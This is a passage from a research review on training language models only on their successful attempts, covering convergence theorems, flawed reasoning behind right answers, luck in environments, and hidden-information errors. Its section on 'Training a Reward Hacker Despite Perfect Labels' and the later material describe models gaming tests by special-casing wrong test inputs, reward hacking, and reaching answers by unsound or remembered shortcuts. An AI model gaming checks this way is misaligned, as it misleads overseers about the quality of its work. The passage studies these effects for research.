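Brun and Sun prove that repeated exact success conditioning eventually reaches the best policy that uses only steps the original policy sometimes takes. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows no faster than log(1/ε), though the constant becomes very large when the best two options are nearly equal. For long tasks in which later rewards count for less, their bound on the number of rounds is 1/ε^p, where p depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case limits, and typical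 problems may need fewer rounds. Standard planning methods that know how the task works need only about log(1/ε) rounds even for long tasks.

Brun and Sun suggest that this slowness can also help, because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour. The policy keeps some variety, so further sampling can still reveal which steps work. Discarding failures makes training more stable in another way, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025). Training a model to make failed attempts less likely can ruin it, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, whereas training it to make successful attempts more likely has a limit, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

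Rare steps gain the least in absolute terms. Success conditioning can multiply a step's probability by at most 1/V(s). Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and one step that it takes once in 10,000 attempts always leads to success. After a round of exact fitting, the model takes that step twice in 10,000 attempts. It needs about fourteen rounds to take the step more than half the time.

The χ² limit tightly restricts how much the probability of any rare step can rise. A step with a probability of 0.01% could rise to at most 0.33% under a limit of 0.1. It could rise to about 2.3% if the same limit applied to one common form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two policies.

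Training only on successful attempts doesn't reinforce a step that never appears in one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes the same point about whole answers: this training can make no progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct one.

### A correlation that helps

The theorem holds even when filtering creates strong correlations, because some of these correlations are useful. Suppose a model makes two independent choices, the first right 50% of the time and the second 20%, and succeeds if at least one is right. Both are wrong 40% of the time, so the model succeeds 60% of the time.

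In 500 of 1,000 attempts, the first choice is right, and all 500 succeed. The second choice is right in 100 of these, the same 20% as before. In the other 500 attempts, the first choice is wrong, and the filter keeps only the 100 in which the second is right. A model that fitted the 600 kept attempts exactly would make the right first choice 83% of the time. It would make the right second choice 20% of the time after a right first choice and every time after a wrong one, so it would always succeed.

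The two choices were independent before the filtering, so selection created all of the dependence between them. But the model has still learned a sensible plan, which is to get the second choice right if the first was wrong. To follow it, the model must see the first choice and recognize that it was wrong. A model that couldn't see the first choice would make the right second choice a third of the time regardless, matching the overall frequency in the kept data. It would succeed 89% of the time, which is still better than 60% but not perfect.

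Similarly, in the earlier programming example, the model used the sound method less often, but while the comments were reliable, its average success across tasks with and without a comment rose from 70% to 86%. The theorem assumes that tasks after training resemble the tasks that produced the attempts, so it doesn't guarantee improvement once the comments go out of date. A model can therefore improve as the theorem predicts and still learn a spurious dependency from a correlation created by selection.

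### When the fit is only approximate

An imperfect fit can still come with a guarantee. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reward that reinforcement learning aims to maximize. Such a bound follows from the fact that any positive number r is at least 1 + log r. Take r to be an attempt's probability under the new policy π divided by its probability under π0, and average over π0's successful attempts. The result is

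ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π0) · (1 + ℓ(π0) − ℓ(π)).

Here ρ is the overall success rate, and ℓ is a policy's average loss on the old policy's successful attempts, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the steps in an attempt. Any new policy with a lower ℓ than the old policy will also succeed more often. For example, if the old policy succeeds half the time and training reduces ℓ by 0.1, the new policy must succeed at least 55% of the time.

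However, ℓ is an average over all the successful attempts that the old policy could produce on these tasks. If the model memorizes the training examples, its loss on them can fall while its loss on new successes rises.

Russo gives a different bound, on how far an imperfect model π̂ can fall short of π+ or exceed it:

|ρ(π̂) − ρ(π+)| ≤ √(M·Δ/2).

Δ is the extra loss of π̂ compared with π+, again averaged over all possible successful attempts. M is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often π+ visits a state to how often the old policy's successful attempts visited it. (Russo's proof uses this ratio, but the paper's main text prints its inverse.) M can exceed 1 when chance events outside the model's control helped some attempts succeed, because a model can copy the steps in those attempts but can't reproduce the chance events. When a model only writes text, M is exactly 1 because each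 step has the fixed effect of adding a word or part of one.

Even with M equal to 1, the bound guarantees little unless the extra loss is very small. An extra loss of 0.02 over a whole 300-step attempt averages less than 0.0001 per step, but it still allows a difference of 10 percentage points in the success rate. In the harmful-step example, the old policy has a Δ of 0.04, and Δ would have to be below 0.005 for this bound alone to guarantee an improvement. The bound also does not show how much data a model needs to reach a given Δ, or how well it will do on tasks of a different kind.

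Real training falls far short of an exact fit. If the text of an attempt alone determines whether it passes the check, π+ can produce only the old policy's successful attempts. After a single round, an exact fit would therefore always solve every training problem that the old policy had some chance of solving. To do this, the model would have to identify at every word which continuations lead to a right answer. The first RFT experiments produced far smaller gains, about six percentage points at most.

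### Why more filtered data can still hurt

Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate levelled off or rose as they trained on more correct self-generated solutions. Neither their paper nor Russo's discusses the other's result, so the reconciliation here is this report's own analysis.

Part of the conflict disappears because the two results involve different comparisons. The theorem compares a trained model with the policy that produced its training data, while Setlur and colleagues' curve compares models trained on different numbers of solutions. A model could therefore get worse as its training set grows and still be better than the policy it learned from.

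The guarantee also depends on five assumptions that often fail in practice: the model fits the data exactly, the data is unlimited, the sampling is unaltered, the model sees the full state, and the success check matches the goal.

The need for an exact fit and the need for unlimited data are closely connected. Setlur and colleagues added solutions but no new problems, and they measured errors on other problems. More solutions to the same problems give a more accurate estimate of π+ on those problems, but they add less and less information about π+ on new ones. A network can keep reducing its training loss by memorizing particular solutions, including their useless steps.

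Researchers could use the lower bound above to test this explanation. If a trained model succeeds less often on new problems than the policy it learned from, it must also be worse at predicting that policy's correct solutions to those problems, which can be measured directly. The shortage of data is worse for hard problems because a model that rarely solves a problem needs many attempts to produce one usable solution. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) argues, partly for this reason, that common filtering methods are too coarse to match exact conditioning.

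Developers often alter the sample as well, for example by keeping only the most dissimilar correct solutions. A step's share of the training data then depends on π0(a|s) · Q(s,a) · k(s,a), where k is the chance that a successful attempt containing the step survives the extra selection. In the harmful-step example, filtering on success halves the odds of the step. A diversity rule that favoured solutions with the step by more than two to one would instead raise them. At four to one, the step would appear in 46% of the training data, up from 30% of the original attempts, and a model that fit this data exactly would succeed 62% of the time, down from 68%. The experiment with inserted steps departs further from the theorem, because the researchers added those steps to attempts that had already succeeded.

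A cap on solutions per problem also changes how much each problem counts. Davis and Recht analyse a procedure that samples answers to a question until it has a fixed number of correct ones, then trains on those. If p is the model's probability of answering the question correctly, the training step on average follows the gradient of log p, whereas the basic reward formula follows the gradient of p. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a given rise in p counts 80 times as much for a question the model gets right 1% of the time as for one it gets right 80% of the time.

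With an exact fit, this difference would not matter, because both procedures would do best by putting all the probability on correct answers. But in a real network, training on one question changes the answers to others, and Davis and Recht say the practical effect of the weighting is hard to guess.

A full view of the state means the trained model has access to everything that influenced the steps it imitates. STaR breaks this assumption when it generates solutions with the answer as a hint and then trains the model without the hint. Pooling attempts from several sources causes a related problem, because the guarantee then applies to the mixture and not to any one policy in it. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time, and its developers pool its attempts equally with those of a model that succeeds 40% of the time. If the trained model imitates each source in proportion to that source's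 successes, and nothing else changes, it will succeed 67% of the time, which is better than the mixture's 60% but worse than its original 80%.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that pooling can do this kind of damage in a method for training one policy on many tasks. The method counts a failed attempt at one task as a success at whatever the attempt did achieve. For each task, this is in effect averaging the policies for all the tasks and then reweighting the average by Q. The reweighted policy is better than the average, as in Russo's theorem, but it can still be worse than the original policy for that task. In their two-task example, the final policies received about 13% less reward than the original ones. A larger network or more data would not help, because even a perfect fit has the same fault. Ordinary outcome filtering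 does not relabel failures, so the result does not apply to it directly.

The final assumption is that passing the check and achieving the goal are the same thing. Where they differ, Russo derives an exact formula for the first-order effect at each state:

gain with the check / gain with the true goal = √(Ĩ/I) × correlation.

Both gains are measured in true success. Ĩ is the action-influence calculated from the check, I is the action-influence calculated from the goal, and the correlation is between the steps' advantages under the check and under the goal. An imperfect check can speed up learning if it separates good steps from bad more sharply than the goal does. Russo shows that this can happen when developers count only high-scoring attempts as successes. But if the correlation is negative, even an exact fit lowers the true success rate.

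In the harmful-step example, suppose the step leads to a correct result 40% of the time but passes the check 90% of the time, while attempts without it are correct 80% of the time and pass at the same rate. Filtering now raises the step's share from 30% to 32.5%, and true success falls from 68% to 67%. Each further round makes the step more common and raises the share of attempts that pass the check.

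## Whether checking only the final answer is the fault

A third view is that discarding failures is justified and does no damage, and that the problem is a check that lets through false positives, meaning attempts that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* takes this position. It argues that these "lucky guesses" cause self-training to stall, and it proposes a stricter check.

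A stricter check would fix the programming example from the first section. If the filter rejected every solution that lacked the sound method, 450 of the 1,000 attempts would remain, half of them with the cue. A model that fitted them exactly would always use the sound method, with or without the cue. But a stricter check could still miss the useless step in the problem about Betty's wallet. Doubling $100 does give $200, so a check that each step is true would pass it. Catching it would require checking that each step is needed, which is closer to the step-level credit that a later section covers.

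### How guesses get into the training data

Suppose half of a model's attempts at multiple-choice questions use sound reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the other half are guesses. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right. Out of 1,000 attempts, a filter that checks only the final answer keeps 500 sound ones and 100 guesses, so guesses make up one sixth of the training data. With two options, it keeps 250 guesses, which make up one third. With k options, guesses make up 1/(k + 1) of the data.

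Filtering has still made guesses rarer, since they began as half of all attempts. If the model fitted the kept attempts exactly, each further round would divide the odds of a guess by the number of options. With five options, guesses would make up about 4% of the kept attempts after the second round.

Guesses are harder to remove when few of the model's attempts are sound. If only one attempt in ten is sound and the rest are guesses, guesses make up 64% of the kept attempts on five-option questions. If no attempt at a question is sound, every kept attempt at it is a guess, and further filtering can't raise the share of sound ones.

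Sampling more attempts can make this worse. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half the questions and guesses on the rest. With one attempt per question, guesses again make up one sixth of the kept solutions. If the developers instead sample eight attempts per question and keep one correct solution if there is one, guesses make up 45% of the training data, because at least one of eight guesses is right on 83% of the questions the model guesses on.

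Zelikman and colleagues found both problems with STaR. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning raise the chance of a right guess from 20% to about 30%. They warn that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor explanations, and they call filtering these out an open problem. Sampling with more randomness to collect more solutions produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On addition problems, the model's written working became nonsense.

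The paper includes several examples of right answers with bad explanations. One question was what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home. The model's explanation was that squirrels are not small dogs, and it then chose "tree". Another example comes from a version of the method whose training data included some questions with the answer given as a hint. The model's explanation was that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France could be at the airport, but it then answered "train station", the official answer. It had apparently learned that the hint was always right, so its reasoning no longer affected its answer.

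Even so, filtering on answers seems to have improved the explanations on average. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without STaR training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the explanations for a sample of them. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model's explanations to human-written ones by a larger margin, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

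Medical exam questions have the same weakness. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) report that a model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions could reach the right answer through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

### A stricter filter over five rounds

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training* compares the two kinds of filter. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. One version of the loop kept every solution with the right answer. Another, called Verified Self-Improvement (VSI), also recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation and rejected impossible values, such as a negative number of people. In the first round, answer checking kept 46,836 solutions, or 78%. VSI kept 30,983, or 52%, so it rejected about a third of the solutions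 with right answers.

The experiment also included a version with no filter and one that kept solutions matching the model's own most common answer to each problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MATH-500 measures transfer, because all the training problems came from GSM8K.

| Filter | GSM8K at start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MATH-500 at start | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
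| None | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Most common answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 45.5 | 46.2 |
| VSI | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 45.5 | 51.2 |

The answer filter was slightly ahead after one round, but VSI pulled ahead later, as would be expected if small faults accumulate. The MATH-500 results fit this explanation less well. Keeping solutions that reached the most common answer let through more solutions than checking answers did, including some with wrong answers, yet training on them transferred better.

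VSI's checks are also looser than the name suggests. The arithmetic check passes a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it finds are right, so a solution with one error in five calculations still passes. If fewer than 500 solutions pass all the checks, the threshold drops to 50%. A solution passes automatically if the check finds no calculations in it, as happened in the first round with about 22% of the solutions with right answers.

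The check for changed quantities can reject sound solutions. It flags any quantity that changes by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart. A solution that starts with "there are 12 apples" and ends, after some are eaten, with "there are 4 apples" would fail. An audit of 100 rejected solutions led to estimated false-rejection rates of 1.8% to 3.5%, depending on the version of the loop. But 1.8% of 100 solutions is not a whole number, so these rates are presumably shares of a larger total. In that case, the share of rejected solutions that were sound could be much higher.

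The pass rates raise another doubt about what VSI removes, because they show no sign of a distinct group of lucky guesses. Among first-round solutions with right answers, 84% passed the arithmetic check, 87% passed the check for changed quantities and 92% passed the check for impossible values. If failures on the three checks were unrelated, 67% of these solutions would pass all three, and 66% did. If the checks had been catching the same careless solutions, the failures would have overlapped and more solutions would have passed all three. The lack of overlap may simply mean that different faults are unrelated.

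The most important limitation is that no version of the experiment matched the amount of data across methods. In the first round, VSI trained on a third fewer solutions and, because each round made a single pass through the data, made a third fewer updates to the model. The answer-filtered model peaked in round 3 and then declined, a pattern overfitting would also produce. Training on 30,983 randomly chosen solutions with right answers would show how much of VSI's first-round effect comes from the checks. Matching the amount of data in every round would show how much of the final gap comes from them.

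Some of the improvement may also come from learning to finish within the test's length limit. The test cut off the model's output at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and every version trained on solutions of at most 1,536 tokens. This doesn't obviously explain the gap between the filters, however.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Much of the other recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. Unlike RFT, this method also trains the model on its failures, but both check only the final answer.

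Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used one language model to judge solutions with correct final answers from three others and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When they penalized these flawed solutions as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

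Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed successes help early in training, when the model has few sound solutions to learn from, but hinder it later. Their method gives a correct solution a reward of 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and gives a wrong solution −1. A flawed success therefore scores better than average while most attempts fail, and worse than average once most succeed. A filter that rejected every flawed solution from the start would lose the early benefit.

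Flawed successes are common even where guessing should almost never work. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the flawed successes of a model trained on right answers into six types. In the most common type, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In other solutions, the right result appeared with no derivation, which they call a miracle step.

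To find out where these results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and examined its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model partly remembered answers from its original training. An answer filter removes most blind guesses because they are usually wrong, but it keeps remembered answers because they are nearly always right.

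They then trained a model with rewards based on a marking scheme for each problem, which penalized gaps in the reasoning. With 1,024 attempts per problem, this model produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for a model rewarded on answers alone. Miracle steps fell by 71%. This supports the view that it matters what the reward checks, although both the training and this measure favoured sound reasoning.

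Automatic checks of reasoning can be much weaker than this. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged 26% of one model's correct solutions to have flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the correct solutions with the worst step-by-step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, but discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The flawed share of the remaining solutions therefore fell only to 18%.

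### Evidence that answer checks can improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding right answers is enough to make sound reasoning more common. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. On average, sound attempts earn (1 − p)(α − β) more than this, and unsound ones earn p(α − β) less. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever α exceeds β.

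The same condition applies to outcome filtering, which multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by α/β. In the guessing example, this ratio is 5 with five options and 2 with two. For remembered answers, it is close to 1. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model's existing biases happen to produce right answers, and that training can then reinforce unsound reasoning.

They tested the argument by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. When a solution needed only a right answer to count, the original model caught up once both had enough attempts. When it also needed sound reasoning, as judged by another language model, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the original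 model's training data ended.

In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the share of right answers that were backed by sound reasoning rose from the start. But many solutions were still flawed even after the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly. On a test with many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

This rise conflicts with the constant 30% that Ding and colleagues measured. The two groups used different judges and models of different sizes, and either difference could explain the conflict. The theorem also describes a single update and treats α and β as fixed, but training can change both. Suppose accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%, flawed solutions stay at 30% of the correct ones, and sound reasoning always leads to the right answer. Then the share of unsound attempts that reach the right answer must have risen from 17% to 55%. Either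 the model has become much better at reaching right answers through unsound reasoning, or the judge is counting harmless slips as flaws, as Ding and colleagues found many automatic judges do.

### Honest results, more cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) suggests that filtering can be unsafe even with a perfect check on outcomes, so letting bad outcomes through is not the only fault. The researchers removed every instance of cheating from the training data and still produced a model that cheated more.

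Their tasks were small programming problems whose prompts included the tests, one of which expected a wrong output. A program could pass every test only by special-casing that test's input to return the wrong output, which the researchers counted as cheating.

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the task. The instruction was to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, or receive no reward. The model cheated 28% of the time.
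2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and kept one that did not cheat, if there was one. They used a language model as a judge and then looked for cheating by hand, which left 146 solutions.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

As a control, they trained the model on honest solutions with the system prompt left in. On new problems of the same kind, the control model cheated less than the original, but the model trained without the system prompt cheated significantly more.

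Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheating solutions with the prompt left in. That comparison probably makes the effect look larger than it is, because a model trained on cheating solutions that follow an instruction to cheat may mostly learn to follow the instruction.

"Perfect" here means free of special-casing, so the solutions did not have to be correct. One of ten sampled solutions printed in the post is meant to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already sorted. The experiment therefore filtered for honesty rather than success in the usual sense.

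The reasoning before the code showed more signs of gaming the tests than the code itself did. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the kept solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning identified the error and included the option of adding a condition to work around it, but the model then wrote the correct function.

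Selection alone can't explain the rise in cheating, because the control model learned from solutions selected in the same way and cheated less. The filter kept attempts whose reasoning considered cheating, as long as the model didn't cheat. But it probably made such reasoning rarer, if attempts that discussed the tests were more likely to end in cheating.

The change of prompt explains more. With the system prompt in place, the model reasoned about how to pass the tests in response to an instruction. Training with the prompt removed taught it to reason that way without being told to. Removing the prompt breaks the previous section's assumption that the trained model sees everything that influenced the steps it imitates.

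The same solutions could push cheating both up and down, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that under the system prompt the model discusses the tests in 60% of its attempts, and that it cheats in 40% of those and 10% of the others. It then cheats 28% of the time overall, and half of its honest solutions discuss the tests. Both figures match the experiment. Without the prompt, suppose it discusses the tests in only 10% of attempts. At the same cheating rates, it then cheats 13% of the time.

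Suppose training teaches the model to discuss the tests half the time, but doesn't change how often it cheats when it discusses them or when it doesn't. Its cheating rate without the prompt then rises from 13% to 25%. With the prompt left in, the same training lowers the rate from 28% to 25%. A model that fit the training data exactly would not cheat more, because every kept attempt that discussed the tests ended honestly. The explanation therefore works only if the model learns the style of reasoning more readily than the honest ending.

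*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up, supports this account. It found that encouraging misbehaviour in the prompt during sampling and removing the encouragement for training makes misbehaviour more common, while the opposite change can make it less common.

The text might also pass on a tendency to cheat that is unrelated to its visible content. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text generated by a model that has it, even if the text seems unrelated to the trait. This usually depends on the two models sharing an origin, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. After training without the system prompt, cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt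 than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. It may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which showed the largest effect.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat could raise or lower the rate of cheating, even though the documents contained no examples of it.

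Two more controls would help distinguish between these explanations. One is to train on the code alone. If cheating still rose, the reasoning could not be responsible. The other is to remove every solution that discusses the tests. If cheating then stopped rising, a check on the reasoning would have been enough, as the third view predicts for its stricter kind of filter.

The researchers consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models cheat today, and they confirmed the mechanism only on these programming tasks and a multiple-choice version of them. Filtering that uses the same prompt for sampling and training matches their control, in which cheating fell. The risk applies to pipelines that sample with special instructions and then train without them, as STaR does with its hints.

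## Whether luck or hidden information explains the success

An honest attempt that passes a perfect check may still have succeeded for reasons the trained model can't rely on. Conditions in the environment may have happened to be favorable, or whoever produced the attempt may have had information that the model will lack.

### Kept runs flatter the world

Filtering changes how often each of the model's steps appears in the data, and it changes the environment's apparent behaviour in the same way. Let P(s'|s,a) be the probability that step a in state s leads to state s'. An attempt that reaches s' succeeds with probability V(s'), so the probability of reaching s' and then succeeding is P(s'|s,a)·V(s'). Dividing by Q(s,a), the overall chance of success after step a, gives

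P(s'|s,a,success) = P(s'|s,a) · V(s') / Q(s,a).

Q(s,a) is the average of V(s') over everything that could happen next. Responses with an above-average Q(s,a) therefore become more common in the kept data, and the rest become rarer.

For example, suppose an agent sends one request to an online service in each of 1,000 runs. The service replies in 700 runs, and the agent completes the task in 90% of them. The request times out in the other 300, and the agent completes the task in only 20% of those. The filter keeps 630 runs with a reply and 60 with a timeout, so timeouts occur in 8.7% of the kept runs but 30% of all runs. A model trained on the kept runs can copy the requests, but the service will still time out 30% of the time. Russo calls such favourable responses "lucky draws" from the environment.

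The guarantee for π+ still holds here, because Q(s,a) already averages over good and bad luck. But the model trains on few examples of handling timeouts, and if its training also includes predicting the service's replies, it will predict timeouts too rarely.

### A gamble that sometimes pays

The best-known example of imitating luck comes from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), which studied the Decision Transformer. This network learns to predict actions from the situation and the total reward that a run went on to earn. The user then asks for a high reward, and asking for a reward of 1 amounts to imitating only the runs that earned 1.

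Their simplest test offers three actions, which the training data contains equally often. Action a2 always pays 1. Action a1 is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third action is another gamble, which never pays exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two thirds chose a2 and one third chose a1. A perfect imitator of these runs would therefore earn, on average,

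(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17.

No amount of extra data changes this result, because the model never imitates the runs in which a1 lost 6. In the experiment, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even at its best setting, while Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action from all the runs, scored the full 1.0.

This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem. If success means earning exactly 1, the imitator succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the random player it learned from. But the imitator still gambles a third of the time. More of the same data wouldn't help, but new rounds of sampling and filtering would, because each round halves the odds of choosing a1 over a2. The average reward would rise to 0.30 after the second round and 0.89 after the fifth.

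Paster and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. The training data mixed games by a skilled program with games by a random player. The Decision Transformer won 57% of its games, compared with 70% for Conservative Q-Learning. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million steps instead of 5% of them made no difference to its performance.

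They also prove that for imitation to reliably reproduce a result, selecting the runs with that result must leave the environment's apparent behaviour unchanged. In the formula above, V(s') must equal Q(s,a) for every response that can occur. Their method, ESPER, groups runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't help to predict chance events, then labels each run with its group's average reward instead of its own. ESPER earned 1.0 on the gambling task and won 81% of its games of 2048.

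### Separating control from chance

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues developed this remedy further in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). In their opening example, one action gives a reward of 100 1% of the time, and another always gives 10. Imitating the best recorded run means choosing the first action, which has an average reward of 1.

The method gives each run a label z that summarizes what happened later in the run, and trains the policy to predict each action from the label and the history so far. The label may carry information about the agent's later actions but not about chance. To enforce this, z must have zero mutual information with the next reward and the next state once the history and current action are known, meaning that z gives no further information about either. A second network estimates the average reward V(z) of runs with each label. To act, the system samples many labels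 and follows the one with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate V(z) then equals the reward the policy actually earns, provided both networks fit the data exactly and the data reflects the environment's true behaviour. In the gambling example, labels could record which action the agent chose but not whether the gamble paid off, so a1 would get its true average of −2.5.

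Dichotomy of Control includes ordinary success filtering in one of its tests, which uses two slot machines. One machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the player who generated the data chose the better machine only 10% of the time. In 1,000 plays, each machine produces about 90 wins, so a model that imitates the wins chooses each machine half the time. It wins 50% of the time, up from the original player's 18% but far below the possible 90%. The paper's own method came close to the best possible rate.

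Both remedies need the failed runs because they work by averaging a behaviour's lucky and unlucky results. If the data contained only successes, every label would have a 100% success rate.

### When success means a high score

Luck does more harm when developers convert a numerical score into a pass or fail. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One machine pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. The original player picks machines at random, and a play counts as a success if its payout exceeds a threshold.

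At a threshold of 0.8, the best machine passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile machine 30%. Filtering therefore favours the best machine, and does so more strongly than if each play counted as a success with probability equal to its payout. But at a threshold of 0.99, the best machine passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile machine 6.4%. If all 99 volatile machines were typical, filtering at this threshold would cut the best machine's share from 1% to about 0.24%.

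Average reward then falls, even though the theorem guarantees that the model is more likely to earn above 0.99. Developers run the same risk when they keep only the top few per cent of attempts on tasks where chance affects the score. Russo's example doesn't provide a general rule for when this risk begins.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Hidden information causes a different error. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

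The model predicts the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert chooses a box, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random, so the real chance of a prize is one half, but it still predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In the notation used earlier for the driving network, the model has learned P(prize | a) = 1, but the correct quantity for its own actions is P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

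Ortega and colleagues show how the error builds up in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The mistaken calculation treats the imitator's own choices as evidence, so each time the imitator picks a machine, the odds that this machine is better than any one rival are multiplied by 6. A loss divides the odds by only 3, so the imitator becomes more confident in a machine even after losing on it. In two of the three runs they print, the imitator settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it chose the same machine 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. When the calculation did not count the imitator's own choices as evidence, all three runs moved towards the best machine.

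These records came from an expert, but outcome filtering, which usually starts with a model's own attempts, can produce the same records. If a model opens boxes at random 1,000 times and the filter keeps the 500 attempts that find the prize, every kept record shows the model going straight to the right box. These records are indistinguishable from those of an expert who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues make the related point that when a system acts on the assumption that it will reach a goal, the assumption gives it false information about hidden facts.

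### Better behaviour with worse beliefs

Training only on successful attempts can improve a model's behavior while distorting its expectations. Suppose a model begins each task with a blind guess about some fact, such as which file contains a bug, and the guess is right half the time. In half of its attempts, the model relies on the guess and succeeds 50% of the time. In the other half, it checks first and succeeds 90% of the time.

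| In 1,000 attempts | Number | Kept | Share of kept attempts | Guess right when relied on, all attempts | Guess right when relied on, kept attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the guess | 500 | 250 | 36% | 50% | 100% |
| Checks first | 500 | 450 | 64% | – | – |

Exact imitation of the 700 kept attempts would reduce reliance on guesses from 50% to 36% and raise the success rate from 70% to 76%. This improvement follows from the theorem. But in all 250 kept attempts that relied on the guess, the guess was right. The formula for the environment's apparent behaviour gives the same result. Before filtering, the guess is right with probability 0.5. V is 1 when it is right, and Q is 0.5, so the probability that it is right after filtering is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1.

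How much this matters depends on what the model is trained to predict. A model trained only on its own actions guesses less and does better. If it is also trained to predict facts or tool output, it learns that unchecked guesses are always right. Leaving tool output out of the training loss removes only part of the problem, because the model's own text can also state facts, as when it writes, before running a test, that the test confirmed its guess.

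Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested a case of this kind in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have fixed correct settings, and the correct settings of the other five vary from game to game. A small network was trained on games played by experts who knew the full code, and every game ended with a marker for success. The network could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and it still predicted that its guesses would open the lock.

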